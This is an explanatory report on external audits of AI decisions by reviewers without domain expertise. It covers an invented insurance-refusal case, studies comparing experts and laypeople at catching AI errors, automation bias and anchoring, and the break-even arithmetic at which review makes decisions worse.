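# External audit of AI decisions by reviewers without domain expertise

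## What is an external audit of an AI decision, and why would a non-expert do it?

An external audit of an AI decision is a review by someone independent of both the people who built the AI system and the people who use it. An AI decision here means an output that determines or strongly influences what happens in one person's case, such as whether a patient gets a treatment or a claimant gets a benefit. Judging whether the substance of such a decision was right takes domain expertise, which means professional knowledge of the field rather than of AI, law or audit procedure. A non-expert reviewer is an outsider who lacks that expertise, even if they are a professional in another field. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) includes third-party auditors, standards bodies, audit firms, researchers and civil-society groups among those who carry out external audits of AI. People in any of these groups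 may lack expertise in the field being audited, such as medicine or teaching.

### A refused injection

In this example, an invented patient's request has to meet real rules. She is 71 and has pain running from her lower back down one leg. Five months ago she had an epidural steroid injection, which puts an anti-inflammatory drug near the spinal nerves, and her doctor now asks for another. Her insurer requires prior authorization, which means it must approve the treatment before covering it. An AI system reads her records and recommends refusal because the last injection did not help enough, and a clinician at the company that runs the system signs the refusal. She complains, and the file goes to an outside reviewer who has never treated spinal problems.

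The rules come from *WISeR Prior Authorization Reason Codes and Statements* (2026), published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, the US public insurance for older and disabled people. Some of them, such as the limit of four sessions per spinal region in any twelve months, can be checked by anyone who can count. A repeat injection at the same site also requires that the earlier one improved pain, function or both by at least 50% for at least three months, measured on the same scale.

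Her pain score fell from 8 to 5 out of 10, an improvement of 37.5%, so the arithmetic in the AI system's stated reason is correct. But her record also contains a disability questionnaire, where lower scores mean less disability. Her score on it fell from 52 to 24 and stayed there for four months, a 54% improvement in function. The rule accepts improvement in function in place of improvement in pain, so the refusal was wrong if she meets the other criteria. A back-pain doctor would probably notice this quickly. A reviewer without that expertise might confirm the pain arithmetic and mistake the falling questionnaire score for a decline in function.

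Other questions in the file are harder and can't be answered by counting, such as whether her leg pain comes from an irritated nerve root, or whether giving up physiotherapy after two weeks qualifies as being unable to tolerate it.

Many errors can be caught without a specialist. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes a radiologist who documented four times that a patient had no numbness and then received a refusal citing numbness. A careful layperson comparing the two documents could have caught that. In another case in the article, a patient needed an injection in the neck and the refusal concerned the thoracic region. To catch that error, a reviewer needs a little domain knowledge, namely that "thoracic" refers to the mid-back. Both accounts come from the doctors' side, and the chief executive of one vendor in the programme told CBS News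 that he had not heard of any AI hallucinations.

### One file or the whole system

The outside reviewer in the invented case is doing a case review, which means checking decisions one by one. A system audit examines the AI system as a whole, through its records, error rates and controls. Case review might get this patient her injection, but a system audit would measure how often the AI system overlooks function scores, and so might help patients who never complained.

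A reviewer's independence is separate from the level at which they examine an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into layers. The real-time layer includes a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report for one patient, the systemic layer includes a designer who watches for drift (a change in the model's performance over time), and the compliance layer includes a hospital compliance officer who can order retraining. All of these people could be insiders. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) proposes a demanding system audit with error analysis, subgroup testing and adversarial testing, but it makes users and developers jointly responsible for the audit, so this is not an external audit in the sense used here.

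A signature from the company's clinician is not an external audit either. The clinician is one of the system's own users, so the review may be competent but is not independent. In the American pilot programme that the injection rules come from, clinicians employed by the technology companies review refusals, and a separate Medicare contractor reviews appeals, according to CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider Factsheet*. The contractor is closer to an outside check, but it is not fully independent because it also handles payment of the claims.

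Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) write in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* that audits in safety-critical industries such as aerospace require independent external auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence tested at the same level as the fault. Reviewers who work file by file can easily overlook the requirement about evidence. Fifty corrected refusals are weak evidence of an AI system's error rate if they include only cases that people happened to complain about.

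### The four outcomes of a review

Whoever the reviewer is, a review that ends in a yes or no has four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer lets the decision stand | Reviewer overturns it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI decision was wrong** | Missed error | Error caught |
| **AI decision was right** | Right decision upheld | Wrongful reversal |

The table shows a signal detection problem. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring in these terms, with the overseer gathering cues until the evidence seems to justify stepping in. A reviewer who steps in on weaker evidence will catch more errors but also wrongly reverse more correct decisions. To improve on both, the reviewer has to read the cues more accurately, and domain expertise is largely the ability to do that.

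The effect of each mistake on the person depends on what the AI system decided. If the reviewer lets the wrong refusal stand, the invented patient goes without an injection she needed. This is under-provision, which covers delay as well as withholding. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report from Senator Maria Cantwell's office that is hostile to the programme, describes a 78-year-old man who was refused on 4 March 2026 and approved on 30 March. In between, his back pain kept him from driving or leaving the house. If the relief from the invented patient's first injection had instead lasted five weeks on every measure, the refusal would be right. A reviewer who overturned it out of sympathy would then cause over-provision, meaning care that the person did not need, at least by the payer's criteria.

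Audit mistakes have the opposite effects when the AI system has approved an injection. Missing an error gives someone an injection they don't need, and wrongly reversing the approval takes away one they do need. This is why a one-sided audit, which examines only refusals or only approvals, gives a poor picture of the system's decisions. Auditors who look only at refusals will never find an injection that the system should not have approved.

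Over-correction is correction that does more harm than the errors it removes. It can happen even when the reviewer overturns only a small share of the right decisions. Suppose 10 of 100 refusals are wrong. A reviewer who overturns 6 of the wrong ones and 9 of the 90 right ones raises the number of errors from 10 to 13. More generally, if a share *e* of the AI decisions is wrong, and the reviewer overturns a share *h* of the wrong ones and a share *f* of the right ones, the review increases the total number of errors whenever *f*(1 − *e*) is greater than *he*. For a given *h*, the fewer errors the AI system makes, the lower *f* must be for the review to reduce errors.

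A review that adds errors can still reduce harm. If going without a needed injection is twice as bad as having a needless one, the harm in the example falls from 20 units to 17, and the review was worth doing. Over-correction can also affect the whole system, for instance when an auditor's findings lead the operator to loosen a threshold for everybody.

All of this assumes that somebody knows which decisions were right. Usually that is settled by adjudication, in which a domain expert makes the final ruling on a flagged or disputed case, but experts differ. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), experts used written standards to rate the neutrality of AI answers about the news. Their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. When experts still disagreed after discussion in a larger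 group, a majority vote decided. Some of the reviewer error in a table like the one above will therefore be disagreement of this sort.

### Four kinds of non-expert

A layperson has no professional training for reviewing the injection file and may struggle with its vocabulary, but may know about the circumstances around the decision, for example that a patient gave up physiotherapy because the clinic was two bus rides away. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study of AI auditing with educators in Hawaiʻi, concluded that auditing for harms requires situated knowledge that people outside a community may lack. It also warned that treating all community members as equally knowledgeable creates a "veneer of equality". Laypeople know different things, so a panel of them will not necessarily have the knowledge a particular decision requires.

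Audit and legal professionals know how to check a decision against a rule. They would ask whether the refusal included a reason, whether that reason appears in the criteria, and who signed the refusal. A good one might well notice that the rule reads "pain relief and/or function" and that the refusal mentions only pain, but would have to ask someone else whether the questionnaire in the file properly measures function.

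An AI engineer can find faults that nobody else on this list would think to look for. For example, the AI system may have cut off the record after a certain page, or may give a different answer when the same facts come in another order. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns audits of leading AI companies, calls for deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and suggests consortia where one auditing organisation lacks that breadth. For an audit of refused injections, the consortium would also need a spine clinician. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction between domain experts, who can judge whether outputs are accurate, and oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. Domain experts can likewise lack knowledge of AI. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026),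 domain experts helping to design criteria for an automated judge struggled to see how it was using their knowledge, and began to understand only when they saw sample scores with explanations.

The professional from another specialty is the hardest to recognise as a non-expert. A urologist can read a spinal file easily and knows what a nerve root is, but may not know how pain specialists weigh a function score against a pain score. Official procedures do not always distinguish such a professional from a specialist. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a clinician or clinical reviewer to conduct a medical review before the company refuses a request on coverage grounds. It requires specialty expertise in the patient's condition at a later stage, for the call between the treating side and a reviewer that a provider can request when resubmitting.

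### Why use them at all

The main reason for using an external auditor is independence. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that AI companies cannot credibly evaluate their own products, much as companies cannot audit their own accounts. They work with a firm that builds expert-based evaluations, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the argument does not depend on that interest. Auditors inside the organisation that uses the system only partly solve the problem. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), on AI in US government agencies, warns that they may share the blind spots of the teams they review, and suggests the Government Accountability Office and inspectors general as sources of external capacity.

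One reason to use a non-expert reviewer is that non-experts are, almost by definition, independent of the profession. A spine specialist from outside the AI company would know more, but would still belong to the profession. The doctors who know most about spinal injections are largely the doctors who give them and earn money from them. If the worry is that a specialty over-treats, a reviewer from inside it is a doubtful judge. Non-experts may still lack access to the AI. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who can examine their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe them risk legal threats.

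The usual practical reasons for using non-expert reviewers are that experts are scarce and expensive, but these reasons are weaker in some places than they sound. Senator Maria Cantwell's office says that in 2024 more than 18,600 people in Washington state used the services now under review. If each person had one review and each review took twenty minutes, the work would take about 6,200 hours a year, or three to four full-time specialists. A rich health system could find them, although the work spans several specialties and would take doctors away from their clinics. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) says doctors in many low- and middle-income countries are already overwhelmed, so health systems there could not spare enough specialists.

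Another reason is public legitimacy. People who have to live with AI decisions may reasonably want a say in whether the system keeps running, and may not accept one profession's verdict on itself. Abulibdeh et al. propose community-owned governance with the authority to suspend harmful systems, partly because they think clinicians' own supervision often shrinks to cursory approval under time pressure and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The law also creates a need for reviewers. The EU AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk systems.

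One objection to these audits is that a non-expert cannot judge substance. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that non-specialists cannot reliably tell whether health advice is clinically appropriate. A novice might go by the tone or length of an AI response, where a clinician would check whether it triages urgency correctly and separates established protocols from contested ones. Goldfarb and colleagues base this claim on older research on expertise and do not test it on medical decisions; their own experiments concern news. The research they cite only partly supports relying on experts. Kahneman and Klein found in 2009 that expert intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Meehl's 1954 work and later meta-analyses showed that simple mechanical rules often beat unstructured clinical judgement. A non-expert may therefore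 be able to check a decision if someone can write down in advance what makes it right. Such criteria are easy to write for the number of injections in a year, but usually hard to write for the source of a patient's leg pain.

Few studies directly test how far the objection holds for external auditors. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents for audits that look at how AI systems fit together with their surroundings, and kept 58. Nearly two-thirds of those conceptualised or proposed an audit approach rather than applying an existing one. The search ended in November 2024 and covered one type of audit, so it will have missed some work. Much of the usable evidence comes from people in similar positions, such as clinicians supervising their own AI tools, lay participants in experiments and insurers' reviewers. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) found mixed results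 in research on human oversight in general. External auditors could do better or worse than these people, because they usually see the file after the event and cannot examine the patient, but may have more time and less to lose by disagreeing with the AI.

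## Can non-experts tell a right AI decision from a wrong one, and do experts do better?

Laypeople are poor at telling sound AI answers from unsound ones, at least in medicine. Professionals with relevant expertise do better, but they also leave many errors uncorrected, including some that take no expertise to notice. The evidence comes from members of the public, doctors, teachers and student tutors. How well it applies to external audit depends on how closely their tasks resembled reviewing someone else's decision.

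### Laypeople judging medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, now a very old language model, answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer medical questions. Four practising physicians marked each AI answer as accurate, maybe accurate or inaccurate. The researchers classed an answer as low-accuracy if most of its marks were "maybe accurate" or "inaccurate", and 44% of the answers met that criterion. They selected 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy AI answers and 30 answers by HealthTap's doctors. They recruited 300 members of the public for three experiments and kept 294 after screening. Each participant read ten questions, each with one answer.

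In the second experiment, participants did not know who had written the answers. The table below shows their average ratings, on scales from 1 to 5 except in the first row.

| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid (yes or no) | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
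| Would seek medical attention | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

High-accuracy AI answers beat the doctors' answers by a statistically significant margin in the first three rows. Low-accuracy AI answers did not differ significantly from the doctors' in any row. MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, a later summary of the same study, describes the low-accuracy AI answers and the doctors' answers as performing "very similarly", and the statistics don't support a stronger claim.

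If this had been an audit, the lay reviewers would have accepted 87% of the low-accuracy answers and rejected 5% of the high-accuracy ones. They had at most a slight ability to tell the two apart. One of the HealthTap questions suggests why. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A layperson would struggle to tell from the wording which reply was right, and GPT-3's arguably sounds more careful.

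Participants also did not realize how poorly they could tell the answers apart. In the first experiment, they guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right 50% to 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Their confidence in these guesses was close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

The accuracy labels are flawed, though, and may make the participants look worse than they were. The physicians who set them seem to have known that they were marking AI answers. Three of them later marked the HealthTap doctors' answers too, again knowing the source, and this group rated the AI answers as less accurate than the doctors'. Six other physicians, who did not know the source, found no significant difference. Because the two groups were different people, knowledge of the source is not the only possible explanation. Still, some "low-accuracy" answers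 may have been acceptable ones that a physician marked down out of distrust of AI.

The task also differed considerably from an audit. Participants imagined that they were the patient and read a reply of forty-odd words with no accompanying medical record. They had no criteria to apply and were not asked to look for errors. A lay auditor with a case file, written criteria and an hour to review them might do considerably better. Shekar and colleagues expect their findings to hold for newer models. Those models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but it's hard to see why a layperson would find the remaining ones easier to spot.

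### Specialists and non-specialists on the same cases

An older experiment gives fairly direct evidence that expertise helps a reviewer recognise bad advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. The second group is a good match for a professional who reviews a file from outside their own specialty. Each doctor saw eight X-rays with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had produced all the advice, but the researchers told some of the doctors that it came from an AI system.

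Both groups rated the quality of wrong advice lower than that of correct advice, and the gap was more than twice as large among the radiologists. Many doctors in both groups still followed the wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors missed the right diagnosis every time. Another 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other doctors rejected all the wrong advice. Each doctor saw only two pieces of wrong advice, so these percentages are a rough guide to how individuals behave. The comparison between groups is more reliable, and the radiologists did better but could not be depended on to reject wrong advice.

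Specialists' mistakes may also be less dangerous. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, had eight French pathologists grade 115 slides of tissue from the larynx, once with an AI model and once without it, at least two weeks apart. The researchers had trained the model themselves, using a common image-classification design called Attention-MIL. For each slide, the model gave a grade, a confidence score and a heatmap of the regions that had driven the prediction. The grades ranged from normal tissue through low-grade and high-grade dysplasia (abnormal growth that can precede cancer) to invasive cancer.

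The AI raised the share of invasive cancers that the pathologists recognised from 83% to 89%. But across 312 readings of cancer slides with the AI's help, they still missed the cancer 35 times, and in 19 of those readings the AI had missed it too. All 19 involved the same six slides. On four of the six, pathologists had recognised the cancer at least some of the time when they worked without the AI.

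The paper describes four of the pathologists who misdiagnosed these slides. One specialist in head and neck pathology accepted the AI's grade of high-grade dysplasia. Another rejected the AI's milder grade and chose high-grade dysplasia, which was still wrong but closer. A recently certified pathologist and a community pathologist without the specialty followed the AI in diagnosing low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue on slides that showed invasive cancer. A report of high-grade dysplasia at least warns of a possible serious problem. Four people and six slides are weak evidence, but the pattern suggests that counting missed errors may understate the value of domain expertise.

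The same pathologists did less well when they overrode the AI. They disagreed with it in 32% of readings but corrected an AI error in only about 30% of those disagreements. Where the AI was right and the pathologist wrong, they mostly differed over whether tissue was normal or showed low-grade dysplasia, a subjective distinction with little clinical importance.

Expertise made the least difference in a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) analysed a trial in which 22 endoscopists, doctors who examine the gullet with a camera, judged 96 videos with and without the AI system Verit-AI. The researchers classed four of the doctors as experts. The other 18 had practised for an average of ten years, compared with fifteen for the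 experts, so the "non-experts" were experienced doctors, not laypeople. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how often the doctors in each group changed a judgement they had made without the AI.

| First judgement, and what the AI showed | Change | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, AI right | To right | 70 of 183 (38%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |
| Right, AI right | To wrong | 6 of 457 (1%) | 5 of 183 (3%) |
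| Right, AI wrong | To wrong | 15 of 52 (29%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| Wrong, AI wrong | To right | 4 of 60 (7%) | 1 of 24 (4%) |

The most important cases for an auditor are those in which the endoscopist was right at first and the AI was wrong. In these cases, experts and non-experts gave up their correct answer at nearly the same rate, a little over a quarter of the time. When the AI was right, non-experts made better use of its advice. Experts were less likely to accept a valid correction and more likely to abandon a correct answer that the AI had supported, which Roser and colleagues attribute to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine's advice. With the AI's help, both groups were right about three-quarters of the time, while the AI's own predictions were right in 85% of these judgements.

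Experts made very few changes, and some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The expert columns add up to 282 judgements, but four people reviewing 48 videos each should produce only 192, so the experts' and non-experts' judgements may not be fully separated. According to the abstract, 9% of initially correct diagnoses became incorrect. In the paper's table, however, the 9% is a share of all changed decisions (11 of 122) and counts only changes made despite correct AI guidance. About 4% of initially correct diagnoses became incorrect, regardless of what the AI showed.

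Specialists may have no advantage on some tasks. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), ten lung cancer specialists and ten other physicians, some still in training, predicted disease control from real patients' records. Before they saw any AI output, the specialists had a sensitivity (the share of actual positive cases that a reviewer identifies) of 0.68, and the other physicians had 0.77. This suggests that a specialist title guarantees little when the task is to predict a patient's outcome rather than to read a slide. It does not show that the non-specialists judged better, because a reviewer can raise sensitivity by saying yes more often.

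The endoscopists, like the pathologists, could see the underlying evidence and form their own view of it. Their task resembled a well-resourced case review by a professional. The results are of little use for predicting how a lay reviewer would perform, because a lay reviewer could watch all 96 videos without forming a view that they might later abandon.

### Errors that experts let stand

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers reviewed a grade. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were right, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Because the teachers had this list, lack of knowledge cannot explain the results. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposed grade was too harsh. The others saw one with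 a single right answer, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposed grade was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher that either a colleague or an AI system had proposed the 5, and the teacher then gave their own grade. No AI had actually graded the work, though the researchers had checked that the grading errors resembled those of ChatGPT-4o.

The researchers measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one. A teacher who fully corrected the grade would score 0, and one who left the 5 unchanged would score 3. When the original grade was too harsh, the average distance was about 1.4 if it was attributed to a colleague and 1.6 if it was attributed to the AI. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the original grade was too lenient, the average distance was about 1.9 for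 a colleague and 1.8 for the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The distances themselves should worry anyone planning an audit at least as much as the 22%, the finding that got attention. On average, the teachers removed only about half of a harsh error and less than half of a lenient one, no matter who they were told had proposed the grade. They could have corrected either error completely by counting the right answers and doubling the total. Some may have left generous grades alone on purpose, since teachers commented after the experiment that grades should reflect illness, learning difficulties or a child's home life. That would not explain why they let harsh grades stand, or why they did so more readily for an AI.

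Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), is that people take strictness as a sign of competence in an AI but don't give a lenient AI the same benefit of the doubt. The paper's statistical analysis gives this some support, with perceived ability accounting for roughly 73% of the effect. But the teachers rated ability after grading, and on average they rated the AI's ability below the human colleague's even when the grade was harsh. The evidence that the label has an effect seems stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

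The AI label had the most influence on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. These differences are tentative because the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for their counterparts. Still, they count against the assumption that people who are confident with technology will judge it harshly.

This experiment is one of the closest in form to an audit. The teachers reviewed a finished decision with the evidence in the file, and they could overturn the grade. But their task was easier than nearly any real case, because someone had already marked the answers. Teachers with messier work, less time or a supervisor watching might defer more or check more carefully.

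The teachers reviewed a single decision, whereas the physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) had 60 cases from which to learn that an AI was wrong. In two online experiments with 223 physicians in total, each participant treated imaginary patients who had an invented disease. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give an experimental drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. There was no such system, and the labels were unrelated to how patients responded.

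In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, both among the "highly sensitive" patients and among the others. The 105 physicians gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 50. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so it had no effect. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct rating for both was zero.

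Part of the trouble was that the physicians gave the drug to most of the "highly sensitive" patients, so they had very few untreated patients for comparison. On average they left only about three of the thirty untreated in the first experiment, and six or seven in the second.

Vinas and colleagues concede that some of this deference may have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories, and had reason to assume that somebody had already validated the AI. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons justify deference in the treatment decisions better than in the final effectiveness ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing sixty outcomes.

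These physicians were more like clinicians using an AI than auditors checking one. An auditor would normally have the recorded outcomes and could count recoveries for each label, with and without the drug. The auditor would have to think of making this comparison, but it takes only arithmetic and no medical knowledge. A non-expert auditing the system might therefore quickly find what the physicians missed when judging one patient at a time, although this experiment did not test that.

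### Is it really automation bias?

People usually describe results like these as automation bias, which implies that reviewers trust an output too much because it comes from a machine. The way to test this is to present the same output under a human name. When Gaube and colleagues did so in 2021, the label made no significant difference to the accuracy of the final diagnoses. Goulas and colleagues found an effect for harsh grades but not for lenient ones. Before testing physicians, Vinas and colleagues ran their task with anonymous internet users, without presenting the classification as an AI's, and found the same pattern in both groups.

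There is some evidence that people defer to machines in particular, and more evidence that they defer to whatever answer is already in front of them, which psychologists call anchoring. Anchoring is the harder problem for auditors, because a warning about AI would not remove it and almost every audit file contains the decision under review, usually near the top.

Reviewers who are sceptical of AI can still be swayed by its advice. The radiologists in the 2021 experiment rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but their diagnoses were equally accurate whichever source they thought it came from. In Vinas and colleagues' first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor their view of this AI's reliability had a significant effect on how they used the drug. An audit body that picks reviewers because they say they distrust AI may not get any more checking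 from them.

### What reviewers do with a pile of decisions

In most experiments, reviewers see one case at a time. A reviewer with a large batch also has to decide where to look. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes a study in which twelve people checked a batch of student answers graded by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. The participants were students and researchers in computer science and psychology, and all had graded work in their field before. They had a sample solution and 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or just under 15 seconds per answer. The researchers told them to check whether the AI had graded correctly, because university rules required a person to oversee it.

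Most participants began grading the answers themselves, reading each one, deciding how many points it deserved and comparing that with the AI's points. "You still had to read everything, you still had to assess everything," one psychologist complained. Another participant knew that the job was oversight but slipped back into old grading habits because the answers had the familiar layout of an exam.

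Regrading is a reasonable check for domain experts, who know how to do it and can avoid anchoring on the AI's points by grading before they see them. But it saves no labour, and it was impossible in the time available. It is also the one method that non-expert reviewers can't use, because they don't know how to grade a psychology exam.

Participants suggested several ways to choose which answers to check in future. Some would check unusual answers and those given zero or full points, guessing that the AI would be weakest there. Others would focus on students who would fail because of a harsh grade. Some suggested the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. A non-expert could use several of these methods, but none produces a fair sample. For instance, looking only for students whom the AI wrongly failed makes the audit one-sided.

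Participants' feelings had a similar effect. One computer scientist checked answers with full points because that seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points from students. Another looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and enjoyed the work more than the rest of the group. Other participants said they felt frustrated, bored or useless. If reviewers can choose their own cases, they may start to favour corrections that are pleasant to make.

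The workshops resembled an audit in that participants had a stack of finished decisions, an answer key and a deadline. But the workshops were small, and the participants were young and had never used AI in grading. o4-mini had both written and graded the computer science answers, while the psychology answers came from real exams. Most importantly, the researchers were studying interface design and did not report how many AI errors the participants caught, so this work does not show which approach catches the most errors.

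### What non-experts go by

Reviewers who cannot judge the substance of a decision have to rely on other cues. Few of these experiments isolated individual cues, so most of the evidence about them is indirect.

Fluency is a likely explanation. Participants in the second experiment by Shekar and colleagues said they understood the AI answers better than the doctors', with average ratings of 4.58 for high-accuracy AI, 4.48 for low-accuracy AI and 3.97 for the doctors. The answers did not differ significantly in length, emotional tone or a standard readability score, so the AI answers may have been easier to follow because they were more polished. The doctors' answers reproduced in the paper contain typing errors and clipped phrases, while the AI's are tidy paragraphs. Language models produce polished text easily, so polish is weak evidence that anyone has thought about the patient.

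Completeness is also hard for laypeople to judge. They can see that an answer addresses each part of a question, but usually can't see that it leaves out the one fact that matters. The three kinds of answer ranked in the same order on participants' ratings of completeness and of trust. This could be because people trust an answer that looks complete, or because an answer they already trust looks more complete to them.

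The stated source of an answer can also affect how much people trust it. In their third experiment, Shekar and colleagues randomly labeled the answers as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The doctor label raised trust in high-accuracy AI answers but not in low-accuracy ones. Perhaps participants did sense some difference in quality, and the label could help only answers that already seemed good.

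A visible explanation can also persuade people. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) followed up the 2021 X-ray experiment in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, marking the relevant area on some of the images. Doctors from internal and emergency medicine were about 6% more accurate with the marks and rated the advice slightly better. Radiologists did not change significantly on either measure. All the advice was correct, so following it was always right. The paper cites earlier research in which explanations also made people rely more on wrong advice. Neither X-ray experiment used a real AI system's explanations.

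A reviewer's own confidence is a poor guide to whether a decision is right. In the study by Roser and colleagues, endoscopists who changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one after seeing the AI's prediction reported slightly more confidence on average, although the rise was not statistically significant across the 31 such cases. An AI system's confidence score can be more useful, and reading it takes no domain expertise. The scores were low for all six cancers that both the AI and the pathologists missed. The less experienced and non-specialist pathologists followed the AI anyway, even though the score was on the screen and they had received a tutorial and a written guide. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up alert for such cases. However, a reviewer who checked only low-confidence cases would still miss some errors. The model misclassified three slides of high-grade dysplasia as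 cancer, two of them with high confidence scores.

A reviewer's sense that the AI was useful may be the least reliable cue to whether its decision was right. In an experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants sorted samples with the help of biased AI advice. Those who more readily accepted the bad advice made more errors and tended to find the AI more helpful (a correlation of 0.43). If an audit body asks its reviewers how helpful they found an AI system, the most favorable answers may come from those who checked it least.

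## When does correcting the AI make decisions worse?

Review lowers accuracy when reviewers introduce more errors than they fix. This becomes more likely as the AI system improves, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct decisions to overturn by mistake. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, applies the German word *verschlimmbessern*, which means to make something worse by trying to improve it, to people who override AI systems that are more accurate than they are. It lists experiments in medical diagnosis, baggage screening and face matching in which people with an AI's help did worse than the AI alone.

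### The break-even point

The earlier condition for over-correction covered yes-or-no decisions. A more general condition must also account for reviewers who spot an error but replace it with another. As before, *e* is the share of AI decisions that are wrong, and *f* is the share of right decisions that the reviewer reverses. The reviewer flags a share *s* of the errors and replaces a share *c* of those flagged errors with the right decision.

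Out of all the decisions, the reviewer therefore mends a share *e* · *s* · *c* and spoils a share (1 − *e*) · *f*:

change in accuracy = *e* · *s* · *c* − (1 − *e*) · *f*

If the only possible answers are yes and no, overturning a wrong decision always corrects it, so *c* is 1. But a reviewer who rightly rejects the AI's choice of dose, diagnosis or grade can still pick a wrong replacement, as one of the French pathologists did.

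The table follows a reviewer with *s* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.8 through 1,000 hypothetical decisions.

| | *e* = 10%, *f* = 10% | *e* = 10%, *f* = 4% | *e* = 5%, *f* = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 900 | 900 | 950 |
| Wrong decisions mended | 48 | 48 | 24 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 90 | 36 | 38 |
| Right after review | 858 | 912 | 936 |
| Accuracy | 90.0% to 85.8% | 90.0% to 91.2% | 95.0% to 93.6% |

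Only the AI changes between the second column and the third. The reviewer works as before, but the review now lowers accuracy from 95.0% to 93.6%. The operator might not notice, because accuracy after review was 91.2% in the second column and has therefore risen.

The change in accuracy is zero when *f* equals *e* · *s* · *c* / (1 − *e*). For this reviewer, that break-even value is 5.3% when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 2.5% when it is wrong 5% of the time, and 0.5% when it is wrong 1% of the time. At the 1% error rate, even a reviewer who corrected every error would have to keep *f* below about 1% to improve accuracy.

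These figures assume that the reviewer's habits stay the same as the AI improves, but they may change. A reviewer who learns that the AI is rarely wrong may overturn fewer decisions, which lowers both *f* and *s*. The errors that a better AI still makes may also be harder to spot. In-Mind gives some reason to doubt that *f* will fall by itself, since people tend to treat an AI as less reliable than it is even after seeing statistics on its accuracy. The article also suggests that people who are legally or ethically responsible for a decision want to contribute to it. This may also be true of external auditors, who may worry that if they report no findings, people will think they didn't do the audit.

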